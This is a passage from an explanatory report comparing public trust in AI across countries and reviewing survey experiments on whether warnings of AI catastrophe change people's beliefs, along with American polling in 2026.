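With ten countries, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/165. A country that came third on one question and fifth on the other adds 4 to Σd². Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For these ten countries the result is about 0.92, so the squared differences add up to about 13 out of a maximum of 330.

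This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the correlation could come from the choice of countries. The list has five Asian countries known for enthusiasm about AI and five rich countries known for caution. If the five Asian countries took the top five places in both rankings and the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average 0.76. If the order within each group were completely reversed from one ranking to the other, it would still be 0.52.

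The correlation does not show cause either. Expecting growth may make people like AI, but people who already like AI may also expect more growth from it. A third factor, such as national income or a habit of giving positive answers, could raise both shares. The questions also overlap, since a stronger economy is one of the benefits people might have in mind. And national averages cannot show whether the Indonesians who expect growth are the same Indonesians who see more benefits than drawbacks.

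In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of beliefs. One question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which is broader than whether people trust it. The best predictor of a favourable answer was the belief that science and technology make the world better. In a group of ten mostly rich and secular countries, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States, people one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on this belief were about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good. In a second group of ten countries, including Nigeria, Colombia and Pakistan, the difference was 8 points.

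In the remaining four countries, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, they found no clear link. These countries had the least optimism about science of the three groups, but the highest share who thought AI was good for humanity (66%, compared with 61% in the rich group). Within most countries, though, people who were more optimistic about science tended to view AI more favorably, so comparing only the group averages would be misleading. The 66% excludes people who had never heard of AI, roughly one in six in those four countries.

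Countries where people expect economic gains from AI do not always trust it more. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in Japan expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, yet Japan had the second-lowest willingness to trust AI in the Melbourne study. Trust may also depend on who people think will gain. *What is Work For?*, a 2026 survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies, found that just 14% of Britons expected AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. A Briton could expect AI to raise national income and still see no personal reason to welcome it.

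### Trust in institutions

The strongest predictor of trust in AI in the Melbourne study was what Gillespie and colleagues call the institutional pathway. They used structural equation modelling, which combines related questions into single measures and estimates several links at once. The institutional measure had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI literacy (knowledge, training and confidence in using AI) and −0.08 for perceived risks. Larger numbers mean stronger links, and the minus sign means that people who saw more risk trusted AI less. The model explained 79% of the variation in trust.

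The 0.62 probably overstates the importance of general trust in institutions, because the questions behind it ask whether current laws make AI safe and whether governments, companies, universities and hospitals will develop and use AI in the public's best interests. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) distinguishes this confidence in how institutions handle AI from general trust in them. Believing that hospitals and companies will use AI well is already close to trusting AI. In Denmark, where trust in public institutions is high, 72% of people trust the news in their country but only 32% trust ChatGPT.

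The model also pools people from all 47 countries. Indians, for example, are unusually likely both to think existing safeguards are adequate and to trust AI, while Finns are unusually unlikely to do either. Pooling the two groups strengthens the link between these views, even if it is weak within each country.

To separate the two levels, researchers have to model individuals one country at a time and ask about institutions without mentioning AI. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) did this with an online survey of 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the United Kingdom in November 2024. It asked how much people trusted AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they trusted their government, university scientists and people in general. The researchers then used regression to estimate the link between one answer and another while holding age, education, political views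 and other attitudes constant.

The table shows the average answers, and how many points of trust in AI went with one extra point on each scale.

| | Average in Japan | Average in UK | Link with trust in AI, Japan | Link with trust in AI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.41 | 2.48 | | |
| Trust in government | 3.36 | 2.85 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Trust in university scientists | 4.19 | 4.76 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
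| Trust in other people | 3.12 | 3.52 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Optimism about AI | 4.30 | 3.65 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| "AI scares me" | 4.48 | 4.88 | −0.10 | −0.16 |

All of these links are statistically significant. People who trust their government tend to trust AI more, but the link is modest. A six-point difference in trust in government, the full range of the scale, goes with 0.6 to 0.8 points more trust in AI. Trust in scientists matters more in Japan, and optimism about AI matters most in the UK.

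These figures also allow a rough test of whether institutional trust explains the gap between the two countries. Japanese respondents trusted their government 0.51 points more than British respondents did. Multiplying that difference by the links in the table predicts 0.05 to 0.07 points more trust in AI. But Japanese respondents trusted scientists and other people less, which predicts 0.09 to 0.19 points less trust in AI. Together, the three kinds of trust predict that Japanese respondents would trust AI slightly less than British respondents, but they trusted it 0.93 points more. Their greater optimism and lower fear predict 0.18 to 0.30 points more trust in AI, a fifth to a third of the actual gap.

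Even that share should be treated with caution, because Pickering and colleagues measured optimism with eight statements, some of them about enthusiasm for AI and comfort with it, so their measure overlaps with trust. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed both countries at about the same time and found the reverse gap, with more British than Japanese people willing to trust AI systems. The order of the two countries can depend on whether people are asked how much they trust AI or whether they would rely on its output, so an explanation that fits one result may not fit the other.

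Other evidence on institutions is mixed. *Difference in and influences on public opinion about artificial intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) examined institutional trust and other influences on opinion in 20 economies. Flanders and Nungsari describe the effects on individuals in that study as mostly small. In their own analysis, people who thought their institutions competent and honest were more likely to call AI good for humanity in two of the three groups of countries. But after controlling for the other factors in their model, they found that people with more confidence in the government than their compatriots could be less likely to do so. In a 2018 American survey, trust in the organisations developing AI did not predict support for developing it, according to a review of research in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. Support for development differs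 from trust, but the result shows that people's views of an institution do not always extend to its technology.

Distrust of institutions can make AI more attractive, since someone who expects officials to take bribes may prefer a machine to make the decision. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites research in which people from countries with high levels of corruption supported AI decision-making more than people from other countries. Similarly, Ipsos found in 2025 that 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45% trusted other people not to. Some people may trust AI because they trust those in charge of it, and others because they don't. These effects would partly cancel out in national averages, which could be one reason why trust in AI and trust in a country's regulators are almost unrelated across countries.

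### National income, democracy and ambition

Poorer countries trust AI more in most online surveys, but income alone is a poor explanation because so many other things vary with it. Democracy is another possible explanation. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) compared the national averages from the Melbourne study with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. Each extra point on the index was associated with 0.18 points less trust in AI on a seven-point scale, so trust would be about 0.9 points lower in a country that scores 9 than in one that scores 4.

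The link largely disappeared when they allowed for national averages of age, sex, education, income per person and AI literacy. The same five-point difference in democracy was then associated with only about 0.2 points less trust, which could easily be due to chance. The links with acceptance of AI and with its perceived trustworthiness also shrank, but remained statistically significant.

Kiss and Rosa-García also found that democracy accounted for 35–40% of the gap between emerging and advanced economies, and that the gap became small or insignificant once they added the other controls. They got similar results when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. So AI's influence on politics probably did not cause the pattern.

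Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque government may get used to unexplained decisions, and so object less to opaque machines. They also suggest that such people may defer more to authority or defend whatever system they live under. They test none of these explanations. In less free countries, people may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. With only 47 countries and up to 11 predictors, a model can fit the data well by chance. Kiss and Rosa-García also cite a survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries, in which people in flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI than those in full democracies but did not have more trust in AI solutions.

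Ipsos has offered a psychological explanation: people who want to change their current position welcome AI, while those who want to keep it are wary. This fits the contrast in trust between fast-growing Asian countries and rich Western ones. If it also held between individuals, we might expect poorer people to trust AI more, since they have the most reason to want change. But Gillespie and colleagues found that high earners were about twice as likely to trust AI as low earners, and Pickering and colleagues found no significant link between household finances and trust in AI within Japan or the UK. The idea could still be right about countries, because rich people in a growing economy may also want to get richer. Testing it would require asking people whether they want to keep or change their position and comparing their answers with their trust in AI.

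### Use and training

In the Melbourne study, people with some training or education in AI were almost twice as likely to trust it as people with none. About 50% of people in emerging economies had such training, compared with 32% in advanced economies, so it might explain part of the gap. But people who already trust AI are probably more likely to sign up for a course, which would produce the same pattern.

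AI literacy looks far more important when researchers compare countries than when they compare people. In the Melbourne team's model of individuals, literacy had a coefficient of 0.11, about a sixth of the institutional coefficient. In Kiss and Rosa-García's comparison of countries, democracy alone accounted for 47% of the variation in average trust, and adding three measures of AI literacy raised this to 83%. One likely reason is that a country's average literacy also reflects who answered the survey. Where online panels reach mainly educated people, as in India and Nigeria, literacy can seem to explain national differences that come partly from how participants were recruited.

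Pooling data from different countries can distort the link between education and trust in AI. In the Melbourne data, people with university degrees trusted AI more. Pickering and colleagues found that graduates in both Japan and the UK trusted it about 0.2 points less on the seven-point scale than other people with similar attitudes. The two analyses control for different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the Melbourne sample had far more graduates in India than in Germany, so some of its link between education and trust may reflect the difference between the two countries.

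The link between confidence in using AI and trust in it varies by country. In Japan, people who said they knew how AI could help them trusted it more, even after Pickering and colleagues controlled for optimism. In the UK, the link disappeared after this adjustment. British people who feel able to use AI seem to trust it mainly because they expect good things from it.

National patterns of use do not fit the theory well. In the Melbourne study, employees in emerging economies use AI at work more than those in advanced ones. But Stanford HAI's data on whole populations show that adoption rises with income per person, so if use were the main source of trust, rich countries should trust AI more. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* reports that Danes and Romanians differ in how much they use generative AI but trust it to a similar degree.

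Between 2022 and 2024, employees used AI more, but their trust in it for work fell meaningfully in 10 of the 17 countries with comparable data. Using AI can reveal its errors as well as its benefits. *What does the public think about AI?*, an overview by the AI governance research centre GovAI, similarly found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about particular risks.

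### Media and government messages

Piper and Pearman found that North American newspapers publish more cautionary stories about AI than newspapers in China, India and the Middle East. People in North America also trust AI less than people in China and India. Coverage may shape trust, but journalists may also write cautious stories because their readers are already wary. Several of the least trusting countries are in Europe, which the study did not cover. To link coverage to trust, a researcher would need to measure both in the same countries, preferably over several years.

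Few studies are designed to test whether media coverage explains differences in trust between countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. About 10% compared several countries and only 3% analysed news media. Researchers sometimes cite media coverage to explain a result after the fact. Pickering and colleagues, for instance, suggest that fear is more strongly linked to trust in the UK than in Japan because British public debate has presented AI as disruptive or alienating. That may be true, but their survey did not measure British debate or compare it with Japan's.

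The effect of government messages is just as uncertain. The British government has promoted AI as a source of growth since January 2025, yet in the summer of 2026 very few Britons expected ordinary citizens to benefit. The promotion may have failed, or opinion might have been even gloomier without it. Chinese opinion is more positive, and people there hear favourable messages about AI from the state, but they have also seen rapid economic growth. A single national average cannot separate these influences.

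### Do catastrophe messages explain the gap?

The large international surveys cannot show whether people in some countries trust AI less because they have heard more warnings of extinction. They measure how much people have heard about AI in general, not whether they have heard those warnings. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported that in the Pew survey a median of 34% of adults across the 25 countries had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing. Someone who has heard a lot may know about chatbots and homework but nothing about the Statement on AI Risk. The wider literature offers little evidence either, since Biały and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI at the centre of many catastrophe messages, was almost absent from the empirical studies they reviewed.

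The indirect evidence suggests that catastrophe messages are unlikely to explain much of the gap in trust. If they did, the countries that trust AI least should be the most worried about its dangers. But *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), by the international polling and consulting firm GlobeScan, found that 40% of people in both India and the United States were strongly concerned about the dangers of AI, as were 39% in both Indonesia and South Africa. Yet in the Melbourne study, Indians were almost twice as likely as Americans to be willing to trust AI. GlobeScan also found that fewer than one in five people were strongly concerned in parts of Europe, a region with several of the least trusting countries. "Dangers" could mean anything from fraud to extinction, so the question measures general worry, which warnings of catastrophe might affect.

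Fear is also too weakly linked to trust to explain large national differences. In the Melbourne model, perceived risks had the smallest of the four coefficients (−0.08). Between Japan and the UK, the difference in answers to "AI scares me" predicts only 0.04 to 0.06 points of the 0.93-point gap, or about 4–7%. Some of that fear must come from sources other than catastrophe messages, such as films, personal experience or worry about jobs.

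In 2022, before the open letter and the Statement on AI Risk, Brazilians were already far more willing than Japanese people to rely on AI systems. The warnings of 2023 therefore cannot have caused the gap, although they could have widened it. Willingness then fell further in Japan than in Brazil, but nobody can tell whether the warnings contributed to that difference without knowing how many people in each country heard them.

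A better survey would ask each respondent, in many countries, whether they had heard that AI could cause human extinction, where they heard it and how willing they were to rely on AI. But people who already distrust AI may notice and remember the warnings more. Researchers could avoid that problem by running the same survey experiment in several countries and comparing how much one warning changed trust in each.

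## Do warnings of catastrophe change what people believe?

The best evidence on the effects of warnings of catastrophe comes from a survey experiment with 10,800 people, although it covered only the United States and the United Kingdom and did not measure trust. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed participants news headlines. Those who read about existential threats came to think it somewhat more plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe, and their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Smaller studies also found that warnings can change beliefs, at least for the few minutes before people answer the questions, but very few asked about trust.

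### The distraction hypothesis

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis, the idea that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023. The journal *Nature* took the same side that year in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is older than ChatGPT. In 2016, the researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued that misguided fears about AI could divert resources.

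Some supporters add that the distraction benefits AI companies. The *Nature* editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to unwelcome evidence by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with future risks. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of automated systems.

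These arguments make one claim about the public's attention and another about what governments do, and a survey experiment can test only the first. Ministers could spend a whole summit on extinction and ignore biased benefit decisions without any change in public opinion, so a null result among the public would not refute Kayser-Bril.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics are wrong to dismiss existential risk, whether or not discussing it distracts anyone. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) starts from the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end humanity. On this view, people who want to set the risk aside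 have to show that it is extremely unlikely, and major figures in the field disagree about whether it is.

One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as extinction from human-level AI at 5%. Price also argues that regulators have to deal with both immediate and long-term risks, so there is little reason to choose between them. His argument shows why experts should take the warnings seriously, but not whether ordinary people who hear them lose interest in other concerns.

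### What the headlines changed

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments on Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. In each experiment they randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential threats from AI. The second read about immediate harms, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

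In the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a particular problem. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, although the question mixes what AI could do with what it will do. They noticed this and added two questions with ten-point scales, asking how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

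They also registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose their predictions to fit the results. But testing many hypotheses increases the risk of false discoveries. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, so with the usual cut-off of 0.05, three or four of 69 tests would pass by chance in that case. Hoes and Gilardi therefore report p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

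The table shows how much the existential-threat headlines changed the average ratings, with adjusted p-values in brackets.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–10) | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
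| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, the same average change as if 28 in every 100 people had moved up one point and nobody else had moved. The result was weaker on the ten-point scale, where ratings rose by about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% to 7% on the five-point scale. After adjustment, chance could easily explain the ten-point result.

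In February, the headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points rather than lowering it. The June results were in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. A frightening story about AI may make people gloomier about the technology in general, so that concern about one danger spreads to others.

The result that best fits the distraction hypothesis came in May, when people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower (adjusted p = 0.051). This just misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, but it is practically the same strength of evidence as 0.049, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it. The effect would also make psychological sense, because biased hiring software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

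The June experiment did not reproduce this drop. It found a rise of 0.11 points, and the published p-value implies a 95% range from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans on Prolific. But chance alone does not explain the difference between the two experiments very well. The p-values imply that each estimate has a standard error of at most about 0.15 points, and two estimates that precise should differ by 0.53 points or more by chance only about one time in 100.

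One possible reason for the gap is that half of the May participants were British, while everyone in June was American. Each person in May also rated only one randomly chosen immediate harm, while each person in June rated all of them, which should make the June averages depend less on the particular harm. The gap may also look surprising only because it is the largest of several possible comparisons. Repeating the June experiment in the United Kingdom would help settle the matter.

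Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. The University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, described people as much more worried about present risks. That goes a little beyond the data, because participants rated likelihood and impact, and people can worry more about an unlikely plane crash than a likely delay. Extinction also seems to have limited appeal as a theme, since it performed worst in a message test with 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025).

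People also gave catastrophe, immediate harms and benefits similar ratings for impact. If they had taken the catastrophe statements literally, they should have rated the loss of humanity far higher than misinformation. Some participants may have given low ratings to an event they did not believe in, or used the top of the scale for anything serious. Price's principle depends on the size of the disaster, so it is unlikely to persuade people who do not distinguish extinction from lesser harms.

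Several features of the design limit what the experiments can show about real warnings. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, and Hoes and Gilardi did not question them again later. By February 2024 the Statement on AI Risk was eight months old, so many participants had probably heard the warning before, and for them the experiment measured the effect of a reminder. Two years later, AI company leaders called for a slowdown, which could make the same headlines more believable or only more familiar. Because the control group read nothing, part of the effect could come from reading any news about AI.

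Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including feelings toward AI, support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition for responsible development, but they did not measure trust. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI might trust OpenAI less for building something dangerous, or more if its leaders seem honest about the danger. Testing this would require naming the speaker in the text and then asking participants how much they trust that speaker.

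### A longer argument for a willing audience

A talk can present the case for catastrophe in much more detail than a headline can. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares himself gave the talk. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

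Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, talked with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions for another 13. Kestin drew out the argument and also raised objections. For instance, he asked whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because companies train them on human writing.

Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming companies developed AI largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

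That change makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Participants chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range, so the median could move only in large steps. It went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

People who said they knew little about the subject moved most.

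| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts came from only two people, so it can't tell us much about experts in general. The pattern among the other groups is clearer, and it makes sense, since people who already know an argument should learn less from hearing it again. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just found the argument striking might have decided they knew little about it before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are. Asking before the event would have avoided this problem.

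A small amount of reading also had little effect on AI experts' views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts became slightly more concerned about AI risks after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from no effect. The survey measured agreement with claims such as that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it did not measure trust either.

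The Harvard result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kestin and Soares calculated that the data were 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if movements up and down were equally common. But that calculation does not show why people moved. No control group attended a different talk, so the effect of the arguments cannot be separated from that of other influences, such as pressure to agree with a speaker who has just spent an hour making his case. The surveys were anonymous, which should have reduced that pressure without removing it.

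The audience was also very different from the general public. People chose to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, and half of them did not complete both surveys. Before the talk, their average estimate of the risk was about three times the 16.2% average among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Unlike the audience, the researchers were not asked to assume that development would go ahead unimpeded, which probably explains part of the difference. The share of the audience who agreed with the wording of the Statement on AI Risk was 93% before the event and 96% afterwards, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll.

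Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these weaknesses. Their study gives reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change the estimates of interested people, but it cannot show how a sceptical audience would react or how long the change would last. They did not ask whether people trusted AI, AI companies or Soares himself.

### Human-like language and the content of warnings

Catastrophe messages often describe AI as if it were a person that thinks, wants things and makes plans. Critics argue that this anthropomorphic language misleads the public about what AI systems can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether the language matters when the content stays the same.

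The researchers recruited Americans on Prolific between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half of the packets described the system in human terms and half did not. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

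The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including beliefs about losing control of AI, about AI replacing doctors and teachers, and about who is responsible when AI causes harm. They used Bayes factors, which, unlike ordinary p-values, can provide evidence that an effect is absent. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times more likely if the text had no effect than if it had one. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

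A fifth group of 97 people read a packet that the researchers called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One article compared AI's potential to the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and were less confident that testing can make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37). The packet did not clearly change beliefs about humans losing control of AI, which is surprising because loss of control is central to many catastrophe messages.

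Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers, so they did not check whether people who read the neutral packets also became more negative. For safety testing and loss of control, they also asked different questions before and after reading, and did not vary which set came first. If the later questions about testing happened to draw more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall even if the packet had no effect. The result for AI's overall effect on society is much more convincing because people answered the same question both times.

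Confidence in safety testing is close to a judgement of trustworthiness, but Hou and colleagues did not measure trust. An earlier experiment, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), tested whether human-like descriptions of AI products affect trust. According to Hou and colleagues, it found no overall effect, though its results suggest that the effect may depend on the combination of product and wording. The two experiments give writers little reason to expect that replacing "the model thinks" with "the model calculates" will calm readers who have just been told that AI might kill them.

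### Short warnings, progress stories and trust

Before ChatGPT, reading one sentence about the end of humanity barely affected Americans' support for AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 adults from a nationally representative panel in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", a second read that it could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, a third read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

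Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. Average support was 2.41 among people given the warning, 2.59 among those given the hopeful sentence and 2.50 in the control group, which was given neither. Only the difference between the warning and hopeful groups was statistically significant. The margin of error on the difference between the warning and control groups was about 0.12 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the warning.

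Pictures affected support only in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the warning appeared with menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence appeared with Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. People may remember a warning better if it matches a story they already know. Bingaman and colleagues did not ask about trust.

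Messages can also change opinion about narrower effects of AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's impact on the environment and measured their beliefs, policy preferences and intentions. The positive message made people more optimistic about that impact, reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for subsidies to adopt AI. Because environmental harm is much less severe than extinction, the result mainly shows that people adjust their views when they learn about one specific consequence.

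*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments from August 2025 that measured trust. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a study in which an AI chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version of the article emphasised progress and AI's supportive role, and the other emphasised uncertainty, harm and accountability. The trust questions covered people's willingness to rely on the system and whether they felt safe doing so, which is close to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust.

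When articles described the chatbot in neutral terms, readers of the progress version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale. The study's coefficients imply that this advantage was only about 0.03 points when the chatbot was presented as human-like (warm and empathetic), and that it disappeared when the chatbot was presented as machine-like (precise and objective). Averaged over all three descriptions, the advantage was about 0.14 points.

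In the risk version, describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points. Hou and colleagues found that wording hardly matters, but they tried to change the wording without changing the substance. By calling the chatbot precise and objective, the German descriptions also gave readers reasons to think it was good at its job.

The first German experiment had no control group, so it cannot show whether progress stories raise trust or risk stories lower it. The risk article also covered ordinary failures, not extinction, so the result may not apply to catastrophe messages.

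In their second experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues gave 868 people an article about AI and labour shortages that focused on either progress or risk, then asked them to use a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Afterwards, the two groups differed in trust by just 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The risk article made people more afraid, and that fear was associated with lower trust, but the effect through fear was only about 0.05 points. Using a chatbot that worked may have mattered more than reading about AI's dangers. However, an article on labour shortages gave people little information about whether this chatbot could explain brain–computer interfaces, so they had good reason to disregard the article when judging the chatbot.

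## What happened to American opinion when AI leaders called for a slowdown in 2026?

The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in late September. Between the two polls, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly warned that AI could soon escape control and called for a slowdown. In survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and others, researchers randomly chose who read a warning, but in September 2026 the whole country could hear one, and pollsters began interviewing people the day after the most prominent warning appeared. Their polls are good evidence that Americans feared AI and distrusted the people who build it, but much weaker evidence of the warnings' effect, because most Americans already felt that way and few pollsters repeated an earlier question.

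### Opinion before September

Pew has asked Americans about their concern and excitement over AI since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports six years of answers, the latest from a survey on 22–28 June 2026. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
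| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, when millions of people first tried ChatGPT and the open letter and the Statement on AI Risk made the news. The timing fits a reaction to the product and a reaction to the warnings equally well. The 2021 figure comes from a slightly different question, which referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do (Pew Research Center, 2026). The difference probably mattered little, since the new wording gave almost the same result a year later.

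The national level of concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but the levels within some age groups have. Concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 between 2024 and 2026, and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 between 2023 and 2026. Polls that report only a national total can therefore hide large changes in opposite directions.

Other pollsters found that opinion was getting worse in the year before the warnings. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 55% of the 1,397 adults interviewed thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. If the 2025 poll had a similar margin of error, the rise is more than twice what chance would normally produce. Trust in AI-generated information was largely unchanged, perhaps because so few people trusted it in the first place.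 In the 2026 poll, only 21% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time.

A survey by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) found that attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) mentions an NBC News poll in which voters liked AI even less than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. That poll measured AI's popularity, not whether voters would rely on a chatbot.

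Fear of catastrophe was also common well before September. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, roughly 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Most people also wanted AI to move more slowly. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in early May, 71% said AI was moving too fast.

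Most Americans in the February survey also had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly (59%) or that the government could regulate it (67%), according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*.

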